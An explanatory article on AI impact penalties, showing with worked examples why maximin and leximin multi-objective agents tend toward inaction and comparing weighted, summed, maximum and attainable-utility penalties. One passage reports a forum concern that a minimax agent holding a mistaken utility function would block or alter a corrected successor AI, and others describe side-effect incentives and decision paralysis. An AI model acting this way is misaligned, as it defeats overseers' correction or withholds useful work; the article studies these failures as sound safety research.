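# Why AI agents penalised for their impact tend to do nothing when they have many objectives

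## Impact penalties, multiple objectives and ways to combine them

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's score for changing things outside its task. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have proposed such penalties for agents that would otherwise pursue a goal by whatever means score best. For example, an owner might ask a household robot to fetch a cup of tea without disturbing anything else. If the only other thing to protect is a vase in the hall, the robot walks round it and brings the tea. But the owner may also want to protect the papers on the desk, the sleeping cat, the carpet and the neighbours' quiet. Every route to the kitchen wears the carpet a little or carries a small chance of waking the cat. If the robot judges each route by its worst effect on any of these things, it will rate standing still above every route.

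So the robot does less when it must leave more things alone. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue more generally that an agent with dozens of competing objectives and the option of "no action" will probably choose it most of the time, because any action is likely to score negatively on some objective. They offer this as a plausibility argument to motivate their own, softer rule. Whether it holds depends on how the designer scores each objective, what value doing nothing has, and which rule combines the scores.

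### Why penalise impact, and why on so many counts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, thought that writing every unwanted effect into an agent's goal can suffice in a narrow setting but is unlikely to scale to complex ones, because it takes so much human input. An agent that carries a box across a room should not break vases on the way, and an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files needlessly, but nobody can list all such cases in advance. A general penalty on impact would also cover the effects that the designer forgot. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the hope that causing little change is an easier target to give an AI system than the full range of human values.

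Why a penalty and not a ban? Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would stop it from breaking eggs, however high the reward for the omelette. They subtract a penalty instead:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation

Here the deviation measures how far the world has moved from some reference state, and the designer sets the number β. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through a vase, but not the reward for the omelette. The penalty is therefore meant to permit some disturbance when the task is worth it. If the penalty outweighs the reward for every task, the agent loses this flexibility, which was the reason for using a penalty.

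Measuring the deviation with a single number is also difficult, because every action rearranges atoms and the measure has to reflect which changes matter. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI system finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison. People care about a great many particular things, so a measure that reflects their concerns soon becomes a long list. One proposal in the review would track billions of quantities, including the air pressure in Dhaka.

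Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, give ethical reasons for building agents with many objectives. An AI system has to satisfy ethical, legal and safety frameworks all at once. Moral philosophers disagree about what a good outcome is, and according to the account of moral psychology that the paper adopts, even one person's moral intuitions contradict one another. If all this is right, no single formula can describe what people want, and an agent built around one will harm whatever the formula leaves out.

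Smith and colleagues add a more practical reason, Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. An agent that maximises a proxy for the real goal tends to raise the proxy in ways that harm the real goal. If the agent has several measures that are not too closely correlated, and a rule keeps any one of them from dominating, it does not direct all its optimisation at a single measure. Smith and colleagues say plainly that they did not test this idea, so it remains a motivation and not a finding. The idea is also awkward because it favours having more objectives and a rule under which a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another, the same two conditions that together lead the robot to stand still.

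### Scores, Q-values and what counts as zero

Most agents in this literature use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns by trial and error to pick the actions that bring more. Ropke (2026) observes in a dissertation that most existing approaches still work with a single objective, which assumes there are no trade-offs between objectives. In the multi-objective version, an objective is one thing the agent's actions are scored on, and the environment returns a reward for each objective, so each action gets a list of scores.

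Immediate rewards are a poor guide to action, since a step towards the hall table breaks nothing by itself. The agent therefore learns a Q-value, its estimate of the total future reward that follows an action. If the robot usually bumps the table two steps later, the first step already has a negative Q-value for the vase. Smith and colleagues' agent keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and combines them only when it picks an action. Because a Q-value is a total over time, gains and losses on the same objective cancel before the agent applies the combining rule.

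Many rules that reduce the list of scores to one number come close to turning the problem back into ordinary single-objective learning with a complicated goal. Even then, separate scores let a person see which objective is doing badly and change the rule while the agent runs. Some rules compare the lists directly, without producing a single number.

The argument about standing still depends on what kinds of objectives the agent has. The primary objective is the task itself, here delivering the tea. A penalised objective scores zero when nothing is disturbed and negative otherwise, as with a vase that can only stay intact or be damaged. A signed objective can score better or worse than it would if the robot did nothing. For example, if the owner cares about tidiness, the robot can drop a paper on its way through or pick one up. Smith and colleagues designed most of their rules for signed objectives,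 unlike the usual low-impact set-up, where the safety scores are always zero or negative and the task score is typically positive.

The same concern can produce either an objective that never rises above zero or a signed one, depending on where the designer sets the zero. Suppose the owner wants the room at 20 degrees and the score is minus the distance from 20. At 16 degrees the score is −4, and no action can raise it above zero. If the robot does nothing, the score stays at −4. If the designer counts that outcome as zero instead, warming the room to 18 degrees scores −2 − (−4) = +2, so the objective is now signed.

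Inaction means doing nothing, or never finishing the task, and designers usually score it at zero on every objective. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. In the 2021 workshop paper, Smith and colleagues propose the design principle that any rule for transforming scores should keep losses negative and gains positive. This matters because the agent compares its actions with inaction, which has the value 0, as well as with one another.

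To judge whether an agent has disturbed anything, we need a baseline, which is a reference course of events to compare against. The literature has three main candidates. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

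Each baseline has a known defect. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a hungry customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. An agent with a starting-state penalty takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it, because eating is irreversible and the penalty covers the customer's changes as well as the agent's. The inaction baseline fixes this but creates another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt afterwards puts it back, since the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise baseline removes both incentives but requires predicting the delayed effects of each action. Naiff and Goel add that doing nothing can itself be harmful, since a self-driving car about to enter a bend would crash.

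Whether inaction scores zero also depends on the baseline. Its score is zero at every step under the stepwise baseline, by construction. It is zero under the inaction baseline only if the agent has done nothing from the start, because the agent continues to be penalised for earlier actions. It is often not zero under the starting-state baseline, because the environment can change without the agent, as when customers eat their sushi.

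### Four rules for choosing from a list of scores

An aggregation rule turns the lists of scores into a choice between actions. Suppose the robot can run through the hall, walk through it or go round by the study. The scores below are invented and represent what the robot expects to happen, so −3 for the vase might mean a fair chance of breaking it.

| Action | Delivery (primary) | Vase (penalised) | Papers (penalised) | Sum | Lowest score |
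|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run through the hall | 9 | −3 | −1 | 5 | −3 |
| Walk through the hall | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Go round by the study | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights the robot runs, because the benefit of fast delivery outweighs the risk to the vase. If the owner doubles the weight on the vase, the total for running drops to 2 while the study route stays at 4, so the robot goes round. Under this rule, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another, and the weights determine how large that gain must be.

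Maximin compares only the lowest score in each row and picks the action with the highest one. The same idea appears in political philosophy as the principle of judging a society by its worst-off member. Here it ignores the 9 for fast delivery, rules out running, whose lowest score is −3, and leaves the other two routes tied at −2.

Leximin is maximin with a way of breaking ties. It compares the lowest scores, then, if those are equal, the second-lowest, and so on. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are (−2, −1, 4) for walking and (−2, 0, 6) for the study route. Leximin chooses the study route because its second-lowest score is higher. In *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, Hartman, Aumann and colleagues contrast leximin with the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the scores. They note that people generally regard the utilitarian rule as less fair, although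 it is typically easier to compute.

A lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives in a fixed order and uses a later one only to break ties on the earlier ones, much as a dictionary orders words. If the order is papers, vase, delivery, the study route is eliminated first because it scores −2 on the papers. Running and walking tie at −1, and walking wins because it scores better on the vase, so delivery is never compared. With the vase first, the study route would win, and with delivery first, the robot would run. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) presents learning algorithms that provably converge to behaviour that is optimal in this sense, and uses them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

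The rules also differ in how much they assume about units. A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between vases and papers, and Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine a precise one between moral values. Maximin and leximin also need a common scale, because they compare a score for the vase with a score for the papers. If every disturbed paper counts double, the study route's lowest score falls to −4 while walking stays at −2, so maximin now selects walking outright. Only the lexicographic ordering needs no common scale, since it never compares scores across columns.

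The word "leximin" has two meanings in this literature. Smith and colleagues use it for optimising objectives one at a time in a fixed order of priority, which is a lexicographic ordering. Their workshop paper does the same, and its "thresholded leximin" appears in the journal version as "thresholded lexicographic ordering". Hartman and colleagues use the word as it is used in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. There, leximin starts from the worst score, whichever objective it belongs to. In the table, the robot goes round by the study under the social-choice meaning, but walks through the hall under the other meaning with papers first.

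The ambiguity matters because whether the robot does nothing depends on the rule. In the table, standing still would be a fourth row with a zero in every column. Under equal weights the robot still runs, because running scores 5 and standing still scores 0. Under maximin and leximin it stands still, because every other row contains a negative number. Under the fixed order it stands still if papers come first and runs if delivery comes first. An agent is in decision paralysis when every available action scores worse than inaction under its rule. Under maximin, this robot is already paralysed with only two things to protect.

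## Why maximin and leximin choose inaction

The robot would stand still under maximin with almost any scores in place of the invented ones. When the alternative is to do nothing, only the sign of an action's lowest score matters, and a penalised objective keeps that sign from ever being positive. Write Qᵢ(a) for the score of action a on objective i. For maximin, the value of an action is

value(a) = the smallest of Q₁(a), Q₂(a), …, Qₙ(a)

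Inaction scores zero on every objective, so an action beats it only if all of the action's scores are above zero.

### Penalised objectives

Suppose the list contains a primary objective, which can take any score, and at least one penalised objective, whose score is never above zero. Maximin values each action by its lowest score, so no action can have a value above zero. Inaction has a value of zero, so it is always a maximin optimum. One penalty is enough to set this limit, so it is the same for an agent with a single vase to protect as for an agent with a thousand things to protect.

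The size of the scores doesn't affect the comparison. A route that scores 1,000,000 on delivery and −0.001 on the vase has a value of −0.001, so it loses to standing still. Lowering β, the strength of the penalty, doesn't help, because a negative number multiplied by any positive β is still negative. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty instead of a ban so that a good enough omelette could justify broken eggs, but under maximin the penalty acts as a ban because no omelette is good enough.

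The proof allows ties. If the robot finds a route that disturbs nothing and scores 6 on delivery, that route's lowest score is 0, the same as for inaction. Plain maximin then ranks bringing the tea and doing nothing equally, so the agent's behaviour depends on the programmer's rule for breaking ties.

Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the options' scores in order, from lowest to highest. Inaction scores zero on every objective, so an action with any negative score loses at the first comparison. An action with no negative scores wins if at least one score is positive. A leximin agent therefore acts only if it can avoid every penalty and still gain something on the task, however little.

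Avoiding every penalty is hard because the scores are expectations, so even a small chance of damage lowers them. If breaking a vase scores −10 and a route has a one in ten thousand chance of breaking it, the route's expected score on the vase is −0.001. Trips that leave the vase whole score zero, so they cannot offset the loss, and the agent needs a route with no chance of damage. Learning by trial and error makes this harder still. If the agent breaks the vase once in training, a simple learning rule moves its estimate only part of the way back towards zero after each safe trip, so in principle the estimate never reaches zero.

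### Signed objectives

Now suppose each objective's score can be positive or negative, with zero being its score if the agent does nothing. Maximin compares actions by their lowest score, so under maximin an action is strictly better than doing nothing only if it improves every objective. Under leximin, the action only has to improve at least one objective and make none worse, which economists call a Pareto improvement over doing nothing.

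Suppose, again with invented scores, that the owner cares about delivery, tidiness and the warmth of the room.

| Action | Delivery | Tidiness | Warmth | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the tea, pick up a paper, shut the window | 5 | 1 | 1 | acts | acts |
| Bring the tea, pick up a paper | 5 | 1 | 0 | tie | acts |
| Bring the tea | 5 | 0 | 0 | tie | acts |
| Bring the tea, pick up a paper, leave the door ajar | 5 | 1 | −0.1 | does nothing | does nothing |

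Most actions don't affect most things in a house, so a long list of signed scores will usually contain some zeros. An action will almost never produce a strict gain on every objective, so leximin's condition is more relevant for an agent with many objectives.

With signed objectives, inaction isn't guaranteed to be optimal, because the agent has two options that penalised objectives don't allow. It can make up for a loss with a gain on the same objective, for example by dropping one paper and picking up two. It can also accept a risk if the chance of improvement on that objective outweighs it. The outcome depends on whether the agent can find an action that makes no objective worse in expectation.

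### A minimax rule for low-impact AI

An agent that never expects to make anything worse is also what some safety researchers want. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design in April 2015, as one idea from a visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. Her starting point is that the designers do not know the right utility function, which is a function that assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. They believe only that it lies in some set V. The agent then picks

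the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all v in V, of E[v(X) | O; π]

Here π is a policy (a complete plan of behaviour), X is the outcome, and E is the expected value. Taylor calls this the minimax rule. It is maximin applied to candidate utility functions instead of objectives, and it does not require a probability that each candidate is correct.

O stands for observations that the programmers build in so the agent knows which world it is in. Without them, the agent could favour one utility function while lowering another in our world, and count on the reverse happening in some other possible world.

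Taylor also sets each utility function so that its expected value is zero if the agent shuts down:

E[v(X) | O; π = shutdown] = 0, for every v in V

When this status quo is scored as zero, the agent acts only if doing so makes no utility function in the set V worse off. She points out that the agent might be unable to do anything except shut down, for example if V contains both some v and its opposite −v. Any policy that raises the expected value of v by 2 lowers that of −v by 2, so the lower of the two scores is −2. The agent can therefore choose only policies that leave the expected value of v unchanged.

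The guarantee also depends on how much the agent knows. Taylor wants the agent to know everything its designers know, but she doubts that people could write all of that down. The value of the status quo depends on quantities that are hard to calculate, such as the probability that people would build a friendly AI without this agent's help.

On the AI Alignment Forum, jimrandomh (*All of jimrandomh's Comments + Replies*) called maximin a step in the right direction but raised two problems. The first arises when one of the utility functions in the set is mistaken. Suppose the agent predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a new AI without it. The new AI would score badly under the mistaken function, so the agent has a reason to prevent people from building it, or to alter it so that it keeps the mistake.

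Taylor replied that the status quo already includes people designing another AI. The minimax agent won't do anything worse for the later AI's values than what would normally happen, unless that AI's utility function is missing from the set. This exception seems serious for methods that rely on a complete set, because designers who have included one wrong function may well have left out the right one. A mistaken function can also rule out an action that every correct function in the set favours, so designers who add candidates to be safe may end up with an agent that does less.

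The second problem in the comment is that the agent might spend all its attention and resources on one utility function whose scores are far below the others. Taylor answered that the common zero mostly prevents this, but she conceded that one function could be much harder to raise above zero than the rest and would then get more resources. In an invented example, an agent has 10 units of effort to split between two objectives, one that rises by 1 point per unit and one that rises by 0.1. Maximin equalises the scores by putting about 9.1 units into the harder objective and 0.9 into the easier one, so both end at about 0.9 points. Maximising a plain sum would put all the effort into the easier objective, for a total of 10 points.

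As a remedy, jimrandomh suggested a rule that starts out more like a weighted sum and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow.

### How the number of objectives enters

In their 2022 paper on soft maximin, Smith and colleagues apply their earlier argument about agents with many objectives to maximin. They tested agents with only two or three objectives, but they see no reason why an agent with enough objectives could not end up in decision paralysis in some states. In their tasks, a paralysed agent would never finish, and they suspect that paralysis held back one of the threshold-based agents in their experiments. They suggest that a paralysed agent ask a person for clarification.

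They offer this as a possibility and don't estimate how many objectives it would take. With penalised objectives, the earlier proof shows that inaction is optimal with even one penalty. The number of objectives matters because it affects whether any harmless action is left. Leximin would choose such an action, and maximin would at least rate it as highly as doing nothing.

Harmless actions can quickly run out as the number of objectives grows. Suppose that an action harms each objective with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that it harms none of n objectives is then 0.95ⁿ. If an agent has 1,000 candidate actions, also independent of one another, the probability that at least one is harmless is 1 − (1 − 0.95ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

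| Number of objectives | Probability that one action harms none | Probability that at least one of 1,000 actions harms none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | almost 1 |
| 50 | 0.077 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.997 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.034 |

With 100 objectives, the agent can rule out more than 99% of its actions and still almost certainly find one it may take, but with 200 it almost certainly finds none. To have an even chance of finding a harmless action, it must search about 117 candidates for 100 objectives, about 20,000 for 200, and more than 3 million for 300. Searching a thousand times as many actions lets the agent handle only about 135 more objectives with the same chance of success.

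The 5% is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a real agent. If it were 1%, an action would harm none of 100 objectives with probability 0.37, and that probability would fall to 0.007 at about 500 objectives. The result depends at least as much on the independence assumptions.

Objectives are often correlated. If the vase and the mirror stand on the same table, a route that avoids one usually avoids the other. If 100 objectives came in ten groups of ten, and an action always harmed either a whole group or none of it, the chance of harming nothing would be 0.60, the same as for ten independent objectives. Correlation makes paralysis less likely, but it also weakens the protection against Goodhart's law that Smith and colleagues hope for, because that protection needs measures that are not too closely correlated.

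By contrast, two objectives are enough to rule out every action that moves the window if they are opposed. If the owner wants it open and a guest wants it shut, moving it harms one of them. Taylor's pair of objectives, v and −v, is the extreme case.

Candidate actions can also be correlated. If every route to the kitchen crosses the carpet, an agent with a thousand routes to choose from has no better chance of sparing the carpet than an agent with one.

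The chance of harm per objective may also be far above 5% in some environments. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes "inaction incentives" in environments that react strongly to small disturbances. For example, an agent may change the weather just by moving around. Unless the penalty is weak, the agent doesn't act at all. But a weak penalty may allow real damage, because it treats a hurricane the same as ordinary chaotic change. This happens even without maximin, when the designer subtracts a single penalty from the task reward.

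The paper rejects limiting the agent's ability to predict, because the agent needs it to avoid side effects. But under maximin or leximin, better prediction can make paralysis worse. An agent that cannot tell whether its movements will bring rain or sun to a distant farm expects about zero effect on a signed objective for the farm's harvest. An agent that predicts better will find a definite loss for at least one farm. If the objective instead penalises any change in the weather, even the less capable agent expects a negative score once it knows the weather will change.

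### When the agent acts after all

Both derivations assume that inaction scores zero on every objective. More generally, a maximin agent acts whenever some action's lowest score is higher than inaction's. If inaction scores below zero on any objective, an action therefore has a lower score to beat.

Doing nothing sometimes has bad results, as when the self-driving car approaches a bend. Maximin lets the car steer as long as the worst effect of steering is less bad than the crash. In the simulated delivery tasks that Smith and colleagues used, the agent loses a point on its primary objective at every time step until it finishes. Under plain maximin, waiting long enough would therefore score worse than causing one small disturbance.

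When doing nothing scores badly on one objective, however, maximin and leximin can allow more harm than the designer would like. Suppose doing nothing scores −5 on the vase and zero on the papers and the cat, while the only alternative scores −4 on all three. Both rules choose the alternative, although its losses add up to 12 points instead of 5.

Past damage can have a similar effect under the inaction baseline, where the agent is still penalised for it. If the robot has broken a vase worth 3 points and can't mend it, the vase scores −3 from then on, even if the robot stands still. A delivery that loses 2 points on the papers has the same lowest score as standing still, so plain maximin no longer favours standing still. Leximin still does, because the second-lowest score is 0 for standing still and −2 for the delivery.

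Inaction can also score below zero because of where the designer sets the zero on an objective's scale. In the earlier example of the cold room, suppose that heating also lowers the papers score by 1. If the designer scores warmth by the distance from 20 degrees, the lowest score is −4 for doing nothing and −2 for heating, so the maximin robot heats the room. If the designer scores warmth relative to doing nothing, heating gets +2 on warmth but −1 on the papers, so the robot leaves the room cold. The second method only adds 4 to every warmth score. This changes what the maximin robot does, but it wouldn't change the ranking under a weighted sum, because every action's total would rise by the same amount.

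Finally, even when each objective's zero point is set at inaction, the agent acts if all objectives can gain together. More information can make this easier. Taylor gives an example with two candidate utility functions and three outcomes. Outcome x₁ is worth 5 to the first function and 0 to the second, x₂ is worth 0 and 5, and x₃ is a compromise worth 3 to both. Without more information, minimax selects the compromise. If the agent can see a clue that points to the correct function 75% of the time, and chooses x₁ or x₂ accordingly, the expected value is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is correct. Minimax then selects following the clue over the compromise.

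### Max-min learning for fair allocation

Fairness researchers also train agents with maximin, and the agents behave usefully. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) look for the policy that maximises the lowest expected total reward across the objectives. They don't maximise the average because that can leave one objective with very little reward.

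One of their tests is a maze of four rooms with one item of type 1 near one exit and three items of type 2 near another. The agent earns a point on the matching objective for each item it collects. Scores can't go below zero, and an agent that stays put scores zero on both objectives, so any trip that collects both types beats inaction. Their agent averaged 0.96 items of type 1 and 2.88 of type 2, close to the maximum of 1 and 3. An agent trained on the mean of the two rewards averaged 0.76 and 2.56.

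An older way of training on the minimum did worse, scoring 0.64 and 0.60. Park and colleagues attribute this to the zero scores at the start of learning. The older method updates its estimates from the lower of the two scores, which stays at zero until the agent happens to collect both types. The ties that leave a maximin agent indifferent between acting and standing still can therefore slow its training, even in a task where there is nothing to damage.

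In the second test, the agent controls the traffic lights at a junction. Each of the four directions is an objective, with a reward proportional to minus the total waiting time of its cars. All the scores are negative, as they would be for penalised objectives, but doing nothing does not bring them to zero because cars keep arriving, so the agent has to make the worst score as high as it can. With heavier traffic from the north and south, the standard deviation of the four returns was 174.8 under the max-min method and 937.2 under the averaging method.

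Unlike in the low-impact set-up, doing nothing in these two tasks has a downside. In the maze, the agent misses rewards available for every objective, and at the junction, it leaves drivers waiting. Success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a max-min agent would act when doing nothing harms no objective and every other option harms at least one.

Park and colleagues also apply the minimum to whole policies, including policies that choose at random, which can matter for signed objectives. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Maximin picks (1, 1) if the agent must always make the same choice, but tossing a coin between the first two gives it an expected 1.5 on each objective. If the only choices besides inaction were (3, −1) and (−1, 3), each alone would lose to inaction, but an even mixture would beat it with an expected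 score of (1, 1). Mixing cannot make acting beat inaction when the objectives are penalised, because an average of numbers that are zero or negative is never positive.

Whether such a mixture is acceptable depends on whether the agent takes the minimum before or after averaging over outcomes. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fair agent should calculate the expected return on each objective and then apply the fairness rule to those expectations. If the agent applied the rule to each outcome first and then averaged, the coin toss would score −1 every time and the agent would do nothing. Fairness on average seems reasonable for drivers who pass a junction every day, but it is less reassuring when the agent tosses a coin to choose between destroying the vase and destroying the papers.

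Park and colleagues prove a result that gives an exact test for paralysis at the level of whole policies. For any set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, some policy has the highest weighted total. The max-min value is the lowest that this highest total can be made by changing the weights. So if inaction is available and scores zero throughout, maximin cannot improve on it exactly when some set of weights gives no policy a positive total. Putting all the weight on the penalty achieves this for a penalised objective, and putting half on each achieves it for v and −v.

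The learning method uses the same result. It alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and shifting the weights towards objectives on which the policy does badly. At the junction, it ended with weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west.

Later work extends max-min training to other settings. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) train agents for max-min and other fairness goals using only a fixed set of recorded data. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same max-min formula to several agents, with one expected return for each.

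Two papers from 2026 use a rule that contains both the average and maximin as special cases, the generalized Gini welfare function. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and adds them up with weights that depend on their rank:

welfare = w₁ × lowest score + w₂ × second-lowest score + … + wₙ × highest score

Equal weights give the plain average. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), putting all the weight on the lowest score gives maximin, and weights that fall ever more steeply from one rank to the next approach leximin.

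Under this function, whether the robot in the hall acts depends on the weights. The study route's scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are −2, 0 and 6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its welfare is 0.2, which is better than inaction and both routes through the hall, so the robot brings the tea. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its welfare is −0.6 and the other two routes do worse still, so the robot stays where it is. The same 2026 paper also lists a "regularized" maxmin, with a weight of 1 on the lowest score and a small ε on every other. With ε at 0.01, the study route scores −1.94 and still loses to inaction. A route that disturbed nothing would score 0.06 and win. The small weights therefore break ties in favour of the task, but a route with even a slight penalty loses to inaction unless its gain is very large.

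## Weighted penalties and how the number of objectives enters

Under maximin, no gain on the task can make up for even a tiny harm. A weighted penalty allows such exchanges and lets the designer set the price. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the rule as

U = u − μR

where u is the task score, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The penalty with the weight β that Krakovna and colleagues use has the same form. The length of the list of things to protect matters in a new way here. Depending on how R combines them, a longer list can make the penalty larger, smaller or no different.

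### Gain, impact and the weight

If doing nothing counts as zero impact, an action beats it only when the action's gain on the task exceeds μR, so the gain per unit of impact must exceed μ.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the AI can easily come close to. Suppose the robot scored a point for every cup of tea, without limit, and μ were 10. A plan to turn the whole street into a tea factory might produce a million cups, which would outweigh the penalty for any impact below 100,000. If the robot can gain only one point, it never accepts an impact above 0.1. In general, if the agent can gain at most G from the task, it never chooses an action whose impact is above G/μ.

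They put no such limit on R, so the penalty keeps growing with the damage. If R had a maximum, an agent that had reached it could do further damage without increasing the penalty. One formula they suggest, the proposal mentioned earlier that tracks billions of quantities, does have a maximum. It compares the probability of each combination of values if the AI is switched on with the probability if it never was, and R is the largest difference. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so with this formula the penalty is sure to stop the worst actions only if μ is greater than G.

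### Finding a weight that works

Armstrong and Levinstein say the most obvious way to tune μ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. For the robot in the hall, we can take R to be the sum of its losses on the vase and the papers. Running gains 9 with an impact of 4, walking gains 4 with an impact of 3, and the study route gains 6 with an impact of 2. With μ above 3, the robot stands still. Between 3 and 1.5 it takes the study route, and below 1.5 it runs.

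The result changes if R is the larger of the two losses instead of their sum. Running then has an impact of 3 and the study route an impact of 2, so both break even at μ = 3. At any lower μ, running scores higher than the study route. As the owner lowers μ, the robot switches directly from standing still to running and never prefers the study route.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this kind of jump. A designer might lower μ a million times with no effect, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Lowering μ slowly also takes time, and *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a list of doubts about the approach, includes the extra training time among the burdens that competing developers would be tempted to avoid.

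There may also be no safe range for μ. News that an AI had done anything at all could spread, and might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI development. If the AI can predict such effects, even a harmless action has a large impact. It must then either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever μ is.

Armstrong and Levinstein respond by exempting the effects that people want. The simplest version leaves the content of the AI's message out of R. The penalty still discourages the AI from gaining influence by other routes, but the message itself can be dangerous.

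In a more careful version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its advice if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, people announce this. The AI then compares a world in which its own advice succeeded with one in which the random choice did, which has a 1/1000 chance of happening. Picking the winner no longer counts as impact, but other changes still do.

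Armstrong and Levinstein also imagine two AIs that each calculate one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each AI aims for low impact only for the case where the other is off. In that case the laser would miss, so supplying a correct coordinate changes little. Together the AIs save the Earth, but this fails if they are robots that can see each other working. These schemes require the designer to specify the wanted effect in advance, which Armstrong and Levinstein consider much easier than specifying all the unwanted ones.

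### Sum, mean and largest harm

There are three simple ways to turn a list of harms into a single R. The table applies them to two actions by an agent with 100 penalised objectives.

| Action | Sum | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.1 on each of the 100 objectives | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loses 10 on one objective and nothing on the rest | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

Suppose each action gains 1 point on the task and μ is 1. An agent that uses the sum as R refuses both actions, one that uses the mean accepts both, and one that uses the largest harm accepts only the first.

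Summing the penalties makes the agent stop acting as the designer adds objectives. If an action adds 0.1 to the penalty for every objective, the total penalty exceeds the action's gain of 1 once there are more than ten objectives, even though the effect on each objective is no worse than before. The designer could prevent this by dividing μ by the number of objectives, but that turns the sum into the mean.

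When the penalty is the mean loss across n objectives, a loss of 10 on one objective adds only 10/n to it. The agent refuses to cause this loss when it has five objectives but accepts it when it has twenty. Each objective that the designer adds for safety therefore reduces the penalty for destroying one of the others.

Penalising only the largest harm avoids both problems, but the penalty then doesn't depend on how many objectives are harmed. Once an action lowers one objective by 0.1, the agent can lower a million others by 0.1 without increasing the penalty.

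In practice the losses would vary, and the largest tends to grow with the number of objectives. Suppose the losses are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1, so that most are small and a few are much larger. The expected largest loss is then about 0.29 with 10 objectives, 0.52 with 100 and 0.75 with 1,000. It reaches 1 at about 12,000 objectives, whereas the expected sum reaches 1 at 10. An agent penalised only for the largest loss can therefore stall too, but only with far more objectives. If very large losses were more common, it would stall with fewer.

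Armstrong and Levinstein use a maximum in two of their formulas. One sets R to the largest expected change in any of a large set of utility functions. Changes in either direction are included, so making people much better off also counts as high impact.

In the other formula, which has billions of variables, adding variables can make the penalty for the same change smaller. Suppose the AI is certain to change one variable, while ten others behave like fair coins whether or not the AI is switched on. The coins have 1,024 equally likely combinations, so no combination of all eleven values has a probability above 1/1,024, and R is only about 0.001. With twenty coins, R would be about one in a million. This example runs against Armstrong and Levinstein's expectation that extra variables make it harder for the AI to get round the penalty. Comparing the variables one at a time would avoid the problem,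 because R would be 1 however many coins there were.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer gives the agent its real task and a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The agent learns separate Q-values for each auxiliary goal.

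Before it acts, the agent compares each auxiliary Q-value after the action with the Q-value after doing nothing, and adds up the absolute differences. It divides this total by the sum of the Q-values after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. It then multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward:

AUP reward = task reward − λ × (sum of changes ÷ sum of Q-values under inaction)

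Suppose the Q-values for three auxiliary goals are 10, 6 and 4 if the robot does nothing, and 9, 6 and 5 if it opens a door. The absolute changes add up to 2 and the Q-values for doing nothing add up to 20, so the ratio is 0.1. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for opening the door is 0.067.

Three hundred goals with the same pattern would give the same ratio, because both sums grow in proportion. An AUP agent therefore doesn't stall merely because it has more goals. But, like a mean, the penalty can stay small when an action badly damages one goal out of many. If an agent has 100 auxiliary goals worth 10 each and its action wipes out the value of one, the ratio is 10/1,000 and the penalty is 0.0067.

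Turner and colleagues assume that harm is rarely so isolated. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, and damaging a factory's equipment affects every product it could make. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the correct one, even if that goal isn't on the list.

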